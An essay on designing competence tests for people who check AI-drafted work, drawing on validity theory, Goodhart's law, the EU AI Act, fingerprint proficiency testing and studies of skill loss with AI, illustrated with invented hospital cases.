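# Setting Competence Standards for AI-Assisted Work at the Difficulty of the Real Task

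## What a competence standard for AI-assisted work has to show

A competence standard specifies a task and how well a person must perform it before others rely on them to do it. Driving tests and pilots' check flights are examples. Employers and regulators now want standards for work in which an AI system produces a draft, a recommendation or a piece of code, and a person directs the system, checks its output, or continues the work when the system fails. These standards are hard to set well because the test can be much easier than the real work.

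In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital uses an AI system to draft the medication summaries that patients carry home. The pharmacist who will review the drafts takes a forty-minute online course on checking AI output, then scores nine out of ten on a multiple-choice quiz with a pass mark of eight. One question is whether a language model can state something false in a confident tone. Two months later, near the end of a shift, the fiftieth draft of the day lists methotrexate as a daily dose. Arthritis patients take it once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The layout is clean, the other drugs on the page are right, and the pharmacist signs. The hospital's file accurately shows that the reviewer was trained and has a certificate.

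The pharmacist knew that language models make things up, and the quiz tested that knowledge. But the hospital relied on the pharmacist to catch invented statements. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on testing people who have an AI at hand, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out that knowing models make things up is useful but differs from catching an invented statement in one's own work under time pressure.

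### The parts of a standard

The *target task* is the consequential real work that the standard makes a claim about. For the pharmacist, it is finding dangerous errors in AI-drafted summaries while leaving correct summaries alone, at the hospital's pace and with errors as rare as they are in practice. The *test* is whatever the person does to earn the certificate. It is a *proxy* because the hospital measures it in place of the target task. The *pass mark* is the score that separates competent from not yet competent. The *decision* is the action that rests on the result, in this case letting the pharmacist sign alone. It is easy to forget, but it determines how good the other parts have to be. Eight out of ten on a quiz may be reason enough to excuse someone from a refresher course, but it is a poor reason to remove the second reader.

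A *drill* imitates an event in the target task, as when a trainer slips a wrong dose into a practice batch or switches the AI off for an hour. Many drills are *sandboxed*, meaning they run apart from live work and have no effect on it. People run drills mostly to learn, with hints, pauses and second attempts, and a drill that everybody fails may still be a very good one. A test supports a decision about a person. One exercise can be both, but then the hints and second attempts have to go, since each makes the exercise easier than the event. The pharmacist's quiz was a test but not a drill, because nothing in it resembled an afternoon's work on drafts.

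### Three abilities under one name

A certificate of competence "with AI" could refer to any of three abilities. *Assisted performance* is how well a person does the task with the AI available. *Checking* is the ability to find errors in AI-produced work while leaving correct work alone. *Unaided performance* is how well the same person does the task without the AI.

Employers usually care about assisted performance, because they receive what the person and the AI produce together. But a score for assisted work doesn't separate the person's contribution from the AI's. Peh and colleagues observe that a candidate who pastes the task into the assistant and sends back the reply may score as well as a skilled user, in which case the score measures the AI. They also cite work by Riedl and Weidmann, who separated people's ability alone from their ability with AI and found the latter to be a distinct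 trait. An employer therefore can't test people without the AI and assume that those who do well will also be good with it.

Measuring how well someone checks work requires both the *hit rate*, the share of real errors they catch, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct items they wrongly reject or change. A pharmacist could get a perfect hit rate by sending back every draft, or a false-alarm rate of zero by signing every draft. A standard based only on errors caught therefore doesn't distinguish careful checkers from overly suspicious ones.

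Unaided performance matters when the AI is down, or when its work is so wrong that someone has to start again. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe an organisation whose staff review software changes with an automated checker. When the checker becomes unavailable, a policy says that experienced staff will review the changes instead. Strong results from the months when the checker worked do not establish that these staff can review them without it. Gan and Gan add that a person may do better with a tool today while learning less from the work, and that a single measurement taken with the tool present cannot show whether this is happening. There is evidence from colonoscopy and aviation that unaided performance weakens under routine automation.

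Peh and colleagues propose a measure that is close to unaided performance and easily confused with it. After the candidate submits the work, the examiner switches the AI off and asks short questions about the submission. This catches people who cannot explain their own work, and there may be many of them. In a study of programming students that the paper cites, about a third struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code passed every test. But someone who can explain a piece of work may still be unable to produce it alone. The measure also deliberately excludes job knowledge, and the test materials supply every fact the work needs. A pharmacist could pass without having known beforehand how often patients take methotrexate. That is reasonable for a general test of AI use, but the hospital would need a second test for the pharmacy.

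### Two ways a test misleads

In test theory, *validity* is the degree to which evidence supports what people conclude from a score. The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of the score's meaning, not of the test itself. We therefore can't say whether the pharmacist's quiz is "validated" until someone states what a score of nine is meant to mean. The same nine could be good evidence that the pharmacist remembers the course but almost no evidence about dangerous doses.

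Messick named two major threats. The first is *construct underrepresentation*, which means that a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the "construct", the attribute it is meant to measure. The quiz left out nearly everything that made the fiftieth draft hard: the volume, the tiredness, the rarity of errors and the polished text around the wrong dose. Many existing instruments are similarly narrow. Peh and colleagues cite a systematic review by Lintner that found sixteen scales of AI literacy. Only three had people perform tasks, and most of the others had people rate their own skill.

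The second threat is *construct-irrelevant variance*, which means that scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to the skill. Messick called it construct-irrelevant easiness when the unrelated reason helps the candidate. One of his examples is a sight-reading test in which the musician already knows the piece. The pharmacist's quiz would have had this problem if the wrong options had been silly or a colleague had shared last month's answers. Peh and colleagues consider copying an AI's answer a new and unusually powerful source of this easiness. They measure it with the *AI floor*, the chance that someone without the skill passes a test task by the best low-effort use of the AI. On a task that the AI solves alone, the floor is close to one and almost everybody passes.

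A test can also be difficult in ways that are irrelevant to the skill being tested, and this makes competent people fail. Messick gives the example of a subject-knowledge test with needlessly hard reading, but adds that the reading belongs in the test if the job requires it. The target task therefore has to be written down before anyone can separate relevant from irrelevant difficulty. For example, a clumsy screen in a pharmacist's test is an unfair obstacle if the pharmacist will never use it again, but part of the task if it is the hospital's own software.

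Realistic simulations are open to both threats. Messick thought they needed particular care, because a rich setting contains many clues and people may respond to ones that have nothing to do with the skill. If every practice batch contains exactly one error, always in the dose column, a candidate can learn to check that column without using any pharmacology. Reducing one threat can also increase the other. Replacing ten quiz questions with a long written case covers more of the job, but it also gives the candidate something to paste into a chatbot. Messick held that both threats operate in every assessment, so a standard-setter has to ask how large each one is.

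### From a score to a decision

The test theorist Michael Kane provided a way to find where a claim of competence fails. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who run simulations, explains it as a chain of inferences, any of which may be unjustified. An assessor turns a performance into a score. Several scores together are taken to represent how the person performs in the test setting generally. Performance in that setting is taken to represent performance in real life, which in turn justifies a decision.

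The pharmacist's quiz does well on the first step, since a computer marks multiple-choice answers almost without error. The next step, from these ten questions to all similar questions, is weaker than most people expect for tests that ask candidates to do real work. Peh and colleagues report from earlier research that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, so a dependable score takes many tasks. A live AI makes this worse because the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Two candidates on the same task may therefore get drafts of different quality, which would make their scores depend partly on luck.

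The hospital's claim fails at the third step, from test to real job, because no one had any evidence that people who do well on the quiz catch more wrong doses on a busy afternoon. Even if there were evidence that people with the pharmacist's score caught nine in ten dangerous errors, the hospital would still have to argue that this is enough for signing alone. That depends on how often the AI makes such errors, how much harm each one does, and who else might notice.

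An example from surgery shows that the evidence for an assessment can be much stronger at some steps than at others. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* examines a checklist for setting up and docking a surgical robot. Yes-or-no items and clear definitions support the scoring. Agreement between independent raters, who marked blind, is the main support for the step to similar performances. The step to real practice has only partial support: the candidates used a working robot, experts' operating practice shaped the checklist, and scores agreed modestly with an established measure of robotic skill. The last step is the least developed. The paper concludes that the evidence justifies using the checklist to help trainees improve but does not yet justify using it to accredit anyone. This conclusion is more useful than calling the checklist "valid" or "invalid",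 and a hospital could reach a similar one about its AI quiz in an afternoon.

Kane's chain describes a test at one moment, but people change their behavior in response to tests. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it measured once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. A quiz score that tracked careful checking when there were no stakes may stop tracking it once jobs and contracts depend on the score, whether because of coaching, leaked questions or convenience.

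### What the EU AI Act asks for

The question has become pressing partly because it now affects so many people. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) cites a European Commission survey in which nearly a quarter of European workers used AI for work tasks. The question is also becoming a legal one. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and on their deployers, the organisations that use them. Two of its articles depend on human competence.

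*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 26*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support.

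Neither article contains a test, a pass mark or an interval for retesting. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they can work while an automated component is unavailable. Awareness of automation bias is also an awkward requirement, because knowing about the bias may not prevent it. The pharmacist could have defined it correctly on the day of the methotrexate error. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard the requirement is to enforce and argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

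*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, changing when Articles 14 and 26 apply but not their wording. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit Article 14 and some other articles, but not Article 26, for certain products whose own safety law protects people equally well. The Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying both articles, and these would be a natural place for a method of verifying competence.

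The same amendment weakened a broader duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, though guidance from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, says they did not have to measure what employees knew. The new Article 4 asks for measures that support the development of AI literacy, and states that organisations need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A deployer of a high-risk system therefore has two different duties. It must make reasonable efforts to train its workforce at large, and it must ensure that the people who oversee the system are actually competent. A record of training attendance is weak evidence of that competence.

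The training market cannot yet fill the gap. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, corporate or public, does what Article 4 called for, and they describe a market that rewards courses for looking compliant whether or not anyone learns. For overseers of high-risk systems, they propose a documented assessment of competence, reviewed at least once a year and whenever the system changes. They advise against certificates for now, arguing that a certificate without a validated measure would only formalise box-ticking. They are probably right about general AI literacy, but waiting is harder to justify under Article 26, because a deployer who assigns someone to oversight has already judged that person competent, with or without a certificate.

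## Why standards drift towards easier substitutes

Suppose the hospital learns from the methotrexate error and replaces its quiz with a serious test. A senior pharmacist collects forty AI-drafted summaries from the wards, including several with dangerous errors that took an expert some time to find. Each reviewer checks them at the hospital's normal pace and explains every edit. Five years later, the test is an online exercise that nearly everyone passes in twenty minutes. Each change to the test had a sensible reason, and nobody leaked an answer or falsified a result.

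### How a good test becomes easy

The marking changes first. Two senior pharmacists need most of a day to read the explanations, so the hospital switches to multiple choice and a computer marks the answers. The training department saves money and candidates get their results at once. But picking an error out of four options is easier than noticing one that nobody has pointed to. Peh and colleagues describe a similar limit in situational judgement tests, which present a work dilemma and ask what the candidate would do. These tests predict job performance, but candidates choose a described action without carrying it out. The hospital's new paper has shorter answers than the old one, and its marking guide no longer includes anything that calls for judgment.

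New cases also take expert time to write, and keeping the old ones makes scores easy to compare from year to year, so the forty summaries stay in use. This suits the people who write the test and those who have already taken it. Reviewers discuss the cases over lunch, which is proper because pharmacists learn that way. Scores then rise each year while errors on the wards stay level, and people taking the test for the third time beat equally able newcomers. Peh and colleagues note that a test item stops measuring what it did once it circulates among candidates, which is why some computerised tests limit how often any item appears. Pilots' checks have the same weakness when crews know which failure is coming.

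Next, the hospital drops cases that cause trouble. One is a summary containing a dose that two consultants would defend and a third would change, and every candidate who fails on it appeals. Another is a case that most of the hospital's experienced staff got wrong, so the hospital suspects the question is badly written. That suspicion is sometimes right, but other cases are hard because the work is hard. Dropping them spares the examiners the appeals, and some candidates pass who would have failed. Anyone who kept the deleted cases would see that they are harder than the remaining ones, and that the test no longer has any ambiguous summaries although the wards still produce them.

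By now 97% of candidates pass, and the training department cites this in its annual report as proof that the training works. The pass rate could be high because the reviewers are excellent or because the test is easy. Managers have little reason to find out which, because a low pass rate raises questions about their training and leaves the wards short of reviewers. A sign of this problem is that an inquiry follows every year with a low pass rate but never a year when everyone passes.

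Finally, the hospital buys its test from a supplier, and the ward managers choose between two products. One fails three candidates in a hundred and the other fails thirty. Each failure leaves a ward manager one colleague short on this month's rota, whereas the harm from a weak reviewer falls on a patient later and may never be traced back. The managers choose the easier product, the supplier gains a customer, and other suppliers notice what sells. An outside observer would see customers moving towards the tests with the highest pass rates and suppliers advertising those rates.

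### The fingerprint examiners' test

The five-year hospital example is invented, but several of its steps are well documented in fingerprint examination. Examiners compare latent prints, the often partial or smudged marks that people leave by accident, with prints from known people. Accrediting agencies generally require forensic laboratories to give their staff regular proficiency tests, and examiners know when they are taking one. The profession's own standard, written by the working group SWGFAST (2012), describes a testing programme as a reliable way to measure each examiner's ability.

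PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama, was less confident in its 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It wanted test samples to cover the full range of quality that examiners meet in casework, and a disinterested third party to oversee the testing. The report also quotes Christopher Czyryca, president of Collaborative Testing Services, the leading US supplier of such tests. He told a subcommittee of the National Commission on Forensic Science in August 2015 that "Easy tests are favored by the community." His remark is good evidence that customers wanted easy tests, but it doesn't establish that the company supplied them.

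Studies of the tests themselves come closer to establishing that. *Latent Print Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Kelley and Pan, 2019) surveyed 198 examiners who had just completed one of the company's tests, and ran the test prints through an algorithm that rates image quality. The prints were of high quality, and the examiners considered the test relatively easy and representative of their casework. In a related study, *How Do Latent Print Examiners Perceive Proficiency Testing?* (Kelley, Murrie and colleagues, 2019), 322 examiners rated every print on the test shipped in August 2017. On scales from 0 to 10, the average was 4.27 for difficulty and 6.97 for similarity to casework. No print scored below 60 out of 100 for quality. On a more recent test from the same company, 91% of respondents got full marks.

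An easy test can still seem representative, probably because casework includes many clear prints, so a test made of clear prints looks familiar. But Kelley and colleagues found that examiners tended to consider the items they found harder more like casework (a correlation of 0.30). Examiners also considered lower-quality prints more like casework, though that result rests on very few prints. In the journal version of the study, Kelley, Gardner and colleagues (2020) concluded that adding poorer prints might make the test both harder and more representative.

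The missing prints are also the ones most likely to cause disputes. PCAST cites a 2011 study in which examiners frequently disagreed about whether a print was good enough to support any conclusion. Examiners hardly faced that decision on the 2017 test, where the algorithm gave every print at least a 95% chance of an examiner finding it usable. We can't tell from this whether the supplier removed difficult prints or never included them, but either way laboratories had little reason to complain.

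In *Three Attorneys Participate in Fingerprint Proficiency Testing*, Max, Cavise and Gutierrez (2019) report that laboratories then cited near-universal passing as a sign that they had no quality problems and didn't need to retrain many examiners. Individual examiners cited their perfect results in court. The three lawyers, public defenders without formal training in fingerprint comparison, took the 2018 tests themselves. They gave the consensus answer on 33 of 36 comparisons and never wrongly matched a print to a person. Defence lawyers have an interest in making fingerprint tests look weak, and three people are a tiny sample. Still, untrained people probably wouldn't do so well on a demanding test of expert skill.

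PCAST reports that a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, on the grounds that the agency knew of only one mistake. Studies by the FBI's own laboratory later indicated a rate of roughly one in several hundred.

### What an easy test is good for

An easy test can still catch gross incompetence. Someone who fails on clear prints should not be working on smudged ones, and a cheap test that finds such people every year may be more useful than an ideal test that no laboratory can afford. The survey by Gardner and colleagues gives this defence some support, because the test separated inexperienced examiners from experienced ones. That is compatible with the lawyers' result, because a test can identify some weak candidates and still be too easy to show how good the others are.

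An easy test misleads when people treat a pass as evidence about harder work. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 fingerprint examiners, 50 can't do the job at all, 250 can handle clear prints but not poor ones, and 700 can handle both. A test made of clear prints fails 40 of the 50 and passes everyone else. That is useful, because those 40 might have done serious damage. But 260 of the 960 who passed can't handle poor prints, which is 27%, compared with 30% before the test. A court that hears an examiner got a perfect score therefore learns almost nothing about whether that examiner can handle a smudged print.

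The defence is also weaker for fingerprint examiners than for an unscreened workforce. SWGFAST allows only examiners "trained to competency" to take proficiency tests, so training should already have removed most of the grossly incompetent. An organisation can reasonably keep an easy test as a first screen if it describes the test that way and has other evidence of competence at the difficult part of the job.

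### Four ways a score loses its link with skill

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and the remedy depends on which one is at work. In each, a "regulator", here whoever sets the standard, has a goal *G*, such as skill, but can observe only a measure *M*, such as a score, and accepts everyone whose *M* is above a threshold.

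*Regressional* Goodhart occurs even when nobody changes their behaviour. In the simplest model, *M* equals *G* plus random noise, so selecting people with high scores partly selects for luck. If skill and luck each account for half of the variation in scores, a reviewer who scores twenty points above average is, on the best estimate, only ten points above average in skill. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. Resits make it worse, because a candidate with a 30% chance of passing each attempt has about a 66% chance of passing at least once in three, without learning anything in between.

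*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes people into a range where the usual relationship between score and skill breaks down. Among pharmacists working at a normal pace, the faster reviewers may well be better because they know the drugs. If the hospital certifies only those who review a hundred summaries an hour, it will select people who have stopped reading the summaries.

In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests whose scores are correlated partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that skill no longer varies among students as it did, and a score on one test predicts the other less well. A hospital that coaches all its reviewers in multiple-choice technique weakens its quiz in the same way. The reviewers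 may be no worse at their work, but the quiz is less useful for deciding which of them should sign alone.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Deliberate gaming is the obvious form, but a ward manager who sincerely prefers the test with fewer failures also contributes to the effect, as does a supplier who gives customers what they ask for. This variant best fits the fingerprint tests.

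The variants often occur together, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For instance, giving each candidate more tasks reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it doesn't change what laboratories want to buy.

The damage also depends on how far scores can depart from skill. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails, where very large gaps are less rare, favour the strong form. In a skill test, a very large gap would be a near-perfect score from someone with almost no skill. A test that allows even a few such scores is therefore most dangerous when an employer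 uses it to pick the very top scorers.

### How rewards redirect effort

Goodhart's law is mainly about measures becoming unreliable. In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the work being measured also suffers. *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, from the educators' association ASCD, quotes his argument that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". It applies this to American schools, where some states reported dramatic gains on the tests they used to hold schools accountable, but those gains did not appear to carry over to tests with lower stakes.

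The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) reached a similar conclusion in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* by modelling how a rational employee divides effort among tasks, some easy to measure and others hard. They assume that an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. If the employer pays for measured output on one task, the employee will move some hours to it from the others to earn more. The case for rewarding any one task therefore weakens as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure. Under some conditions the best contract is a fixed wage, even when a good measure of performance is available.

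Their main example is a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they could drill the basic skills on the test. The model shows that the critics' position is coherent, but finding out how much teaching time would actually shift requires evidence.

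A test can cause this kind of loss while still ranking people correctly. Education Next, an American education journal, considers a case in which every school spends three weeks on test preparation. Because all the schools prepared equally, differences in scores would still match differences in achievement, but every school would have spent three weeks on activities that build few lasting skills. An employer who checks only whether the best reviewers get the best scores would miss this loss.

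In AI-assisted work, it is usually easy to measure volume, such as how many drafts someone reviews or how many courses they complete. Careful checking is harder to measure because a missed error may not surface for months. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task without measuring it by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it. A hospital that can't yet measure careful checking could at least stop rewarding speed. They also find that it helps to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. This supports separating the people who produce work with AI, whose output is easy to count, from the people who check it.

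### AI training starts with the substitutes

Unlike the hospital in the example, which had a good test and lost it, most AI training never had one. It began with attendance records, quizzes and self-ratings, which are easy to collect and unlikely to cause disputes. A learning platform logs attendance automatically, and nobody fails. One set of quiz questions can serve a whole workforce for years. Self-ratings take even less work, because nobody has to write a correct answer or defend it. The employer who needs every employee to finish the course also chooses it, in a market that, as Velasco and colleagues found, rewards the appearance of compliance. A 99% completion rate is then reported as evidence of competence.

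PCAST rejected the equivalent claim about forensic examiners. It held that training in a method does not make someone able to apply it reliably, and that the only way to establish this ability is to measure how often the person is right.

Researchers also rely heavily on self-ratings. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) covered 22 validation studies and found that only three of sixteen scales were performance-based. Overall the scales had good internal consistency, which means that people who rated themselves highly on one item tended to do so on the others. We would expect this whether a scale measured skill or confidence. Few of the studies made checks that might separate the two, such as whether the items cover the right content or whether scores relate to other measures as they should, and none tested for measurement error.

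Newer reviews suggest little has changed. *On the Measurement of AI Literacy Among Students in Higher Education* examined 39 studies and found that most relied on self-report and few used objective tests. It counted studies, whereas Lintner counted scales, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The studies most often used the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale, on which people answer twelve questions about their own awareness, use, evaluation and ethics.

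*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review and meta-analysis of measures of generative-AI use, recommends self-ratings for finding out what training people need, how confident they are, and whether they feel they have improved. It objects to using them to decide who is proficient, because respondents may be overconfident or underconfident, and studies that measured both self-ratings and objective performance found limited agreement between them. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) also reports that the two are misaligned. A hospital that used self-ratings to decide who may sign alone would favour confident pharmacists over doubtful ones, even though doubt may prompt someone to look up a dose. Once staff knew what the ratings were for, even the doubtful pharmacists would have a reason to rate themselves higher.

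Better tests are beginning to appear, but an employer can't simply buy one. Peh and colleagues describe a few research projects that measure how people do tasks with an AI, mostly tasks that nobody had screened to see whether the AI could do them alone. Some commercial coding assessments now let candidates use an AI assistant, but Peh and colleagues found no published validation of them. They also cite a 2026 review that found no validated test of the full set of skills needed to control AI agents, such as limiting an agent's permissions, recovering from its errors and checking its work independently. For now, an employer who wants to certify people for this kind of work will usually have to build a test based on the work itself.

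## Defining the real task and its difficulty

Before an employer can build a test from the work, someone has to describe the work. In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system reads each departing patient's record and drafts a discharge summary, the letter from which the family doctor learns what happened and which medicines to continue. A ward doctor checks the draft and signs it. The hospital discharges fifty patients a day, and 2% of the drafts contain a serious medication error, so on average one draft a day is dangerous.

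### Writing the task down

Two examiners could read "Doctors must be competent to review AI-drafted summaries" and build tests with almost nothing in common. A usable description of the task answers five questions.

| Question | Answer for the discharge summaries |
|---|---|
| What decision depends on the result? | Whether this doctor may sign drafts without a second reader |
| Which errors would cause harm? | A wrong or missing medicine, dose or stop date that could kill the patient or put them back in hospital before anyone reviews the prescription |
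| What information and time does the doctor have? | The draft, the full patient record and a telephone; about five minutes, with interruptions |
| What happens if the AI is wrong? | A pharmacist checks a few high-risk drugs; otherwise the patient starts the wrong treatment that evening |
| What happens if the AI is missing? | Doctors write the summaries from the record, or patients wait |

The hospital must take the most care in defining a harmful error. If the definition is loose, a doctor can score well by correcting dates and spelling while missing a harmful dosing error. Peh and colleagues cite data from a medical school's practical examinations, in which many candidates with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety. The hospital should therefore count harmful errors separately from other errors.

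The information a test supplies also determines which errors it can include. If the AI's draft leaves out a blood thinner, a doctor can notice only by opening the patient's record, so a test that supplies the draft alone can't cover omissions. The time limit should come from the software's log of how long doctors take on a normal afternoon, because the official allowance may be more generous.

For the last two questions, Gan and Gan suggest asking what independent evidence remains when a usual check is lost, and whether people's skill will last until help arrives. They also point out that software can still compile after a scanner fails to analyse it. Similarly, the hospital's AI could lose its connection to the laboratory results and keep producing tidy drafts. The description should cover that case as well as a complete outage, because doctors would have no warning that the connection was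 lost.

It makes sense to write test questions only after that. Peh and colleagues call this order *evidence-centred design*. The designer first states the claim about a person, then the observations that would support it, then the situations that would produce those observations.

### Which ability to certify

Whether a doctor should be allowed to sign summaries alone depends mainly on how well they check drafts, which means finding the dangerous one and leaving the other forty-nine as they are. Assisted performance is broader, since it also includes how quickly the ward sends out summaries and how clearly they are written. It is harder to decide whether the hospital should also certify unaided performance.

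Gan and Gan argue for keeping unaided human skill in reserve. In their economic model, an organisation chooses how much practice to pay for. A better automated checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice and has less skill when the checker fails. In their numerical example, the most informative checker raises detection from 86.8% of errors to 99.3% while it is running. But an organisation using it does no routine practice and catches 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75.0% with the least informative checker. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill, so the result doesn't depend on carelessness. A plan to retrain staff after a failure doesn't protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect.

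A hospital manager could reply that the fallback need not be a doctor working alone. Discharge can wait until the next morning, or the hospital can stop issuing full summaries for a day and send a short medicines list written by a pharmacist. Having doctors practise writing summaries by hand also costs money and takes time away from patients. Gan and Gan's illustration gives this reply some support. In it, guaranteeing that staff could catch half of all errors in any interruption adds about 15% to total costs for the organisation with the best checker. Letting staff query more of the work during an outage is cheaper. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lifts initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra skill.

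The reply works well for a two-hour outage but poorly for a two-week one, when the beds are full and patients can't keep waiting. Nor will staff postpone work because of a failure they haven't noticed. The reply also depends on the second check being independent. If two readers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If both rely on the same wrong medicines list, the second reader may catch nothing that the first missed, so 20% would get through.

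Staff therefore need to be certified to work without AI where an outage could plausibly last longer than the work can wait and no independent check could cover the gap. This may not apply to everyone. The hospital could test all its doctors on checking summaries, and require enough of them on each shift to have shown that they can write a safe summary from the record unaided.

### Why one score cannot stand in for another

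An employer who needs evidence of two abilities may measure one and infer the other. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested something close to this inference in a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with only books and notes. Others also had either an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot or a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answers.

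Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than with books alone, and 127% higher with the tutor. On the exam, taken without help, the chatbot classes scored 17% lower than the book-only classes, or about five points out of a hundred. The tutor classes did about as well as the book-only ones. A school that judged the three groups by their practice scores would have ranked the book-only classes last. Asking the students would not have revealed the mistake, because those who had used the chatbot didn't think they had learned less. The exam came in the same session as the practice, so it measured what students had just learned and doesn't establish that people lose skills they already have.

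Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. All the programmers with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. But the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the part of the quiz closest to checking.

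Screen recordings suggest why it is hard to judge a person's understanding from finished work. Four programmers who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. An examiner who saw only the code could hardly have told the two groups apart. The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scores may be due more to the people than to the method. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second, after stricter instructions. An employer who tests unaided performance through an unsupervised website should expect something similar.

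Using AI doesn't always make people worse at working without it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) discusses a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI. They resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and seem to have kept some of that gain when the system was down. One possible reason is that the agents saw how customers reacted to each reply, whereas a student who copies a solution gets no such feedback. Because the effect can go either way, an employer can't estimate unaided scores by applying a standard correction to assisted ones.

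Perhaps the hospital could instead combine a doctor's unaided exam result with the AI's published accuracy. The data in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) bear directly on this idea. They cover 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a common AI benchmark, answered by people alone, by two AI models alone, and by people chatting with one of the models. When the model answered with a single letter, as is usual in benchmarks, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer freely, which is more realistic, reduced the difference to 10 points.

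Predictions for single questions were also weak. The correlation between the AI's free-text accuracy and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if the two were the same thing. A formula that used both the person-alone and AI-alone results reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63. One model beat the other by 25 points when each worked alone, but by less than 10 when people used them. Both models are now old and newer ones would give different figures, which is another reason to measure the combination of person and AI that a workplace actually uses.

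Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used the ChatBench data to test whether the people who do best alone also do best with AI. They analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate ability while accounting for each question's difficulty. Ability alone and ability with AI had a correlation of 0.34. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, which allows a more precise estimate, the correlation was 0.64. If both abilities follow a bell curve, these figures mean that between 61% and 72% of people who are above average alone are also above average with AI, compared with 50% by chance. An unaided exam therefore gives some evidence of a person's ability with AI, but not enough to certify them. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals, and their data couldn't certify anyone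 either, because a handful of questions per person is enough to compare the two abilities across a population but not to rank its members.

Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment that is closer to a doctor reading a finished draft than to someone chatting with an AI. In it, 1,621 people received an AI's advice with an explanation but could not ask it questions. They did better than people working alone when the AI was right, but worse on every question it got wrong. They also varied widely in how readily they deferred to the AI, so a person's score with AI partly reflected how often the AI was right. Tsipursky describes the same pattern among 758 knowledge workers. With AI, they did better on 18 consulting tasks that suited it, but were 19% less likely to solve one that the researchers had chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities.

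If a doctor in the invented hospital signs every draft unread, 98% of the summaries they send out will be free of serious medication errors. The doctor's assisted score will be excellent despite a hit rate of zero.

### Drawing cases from real work

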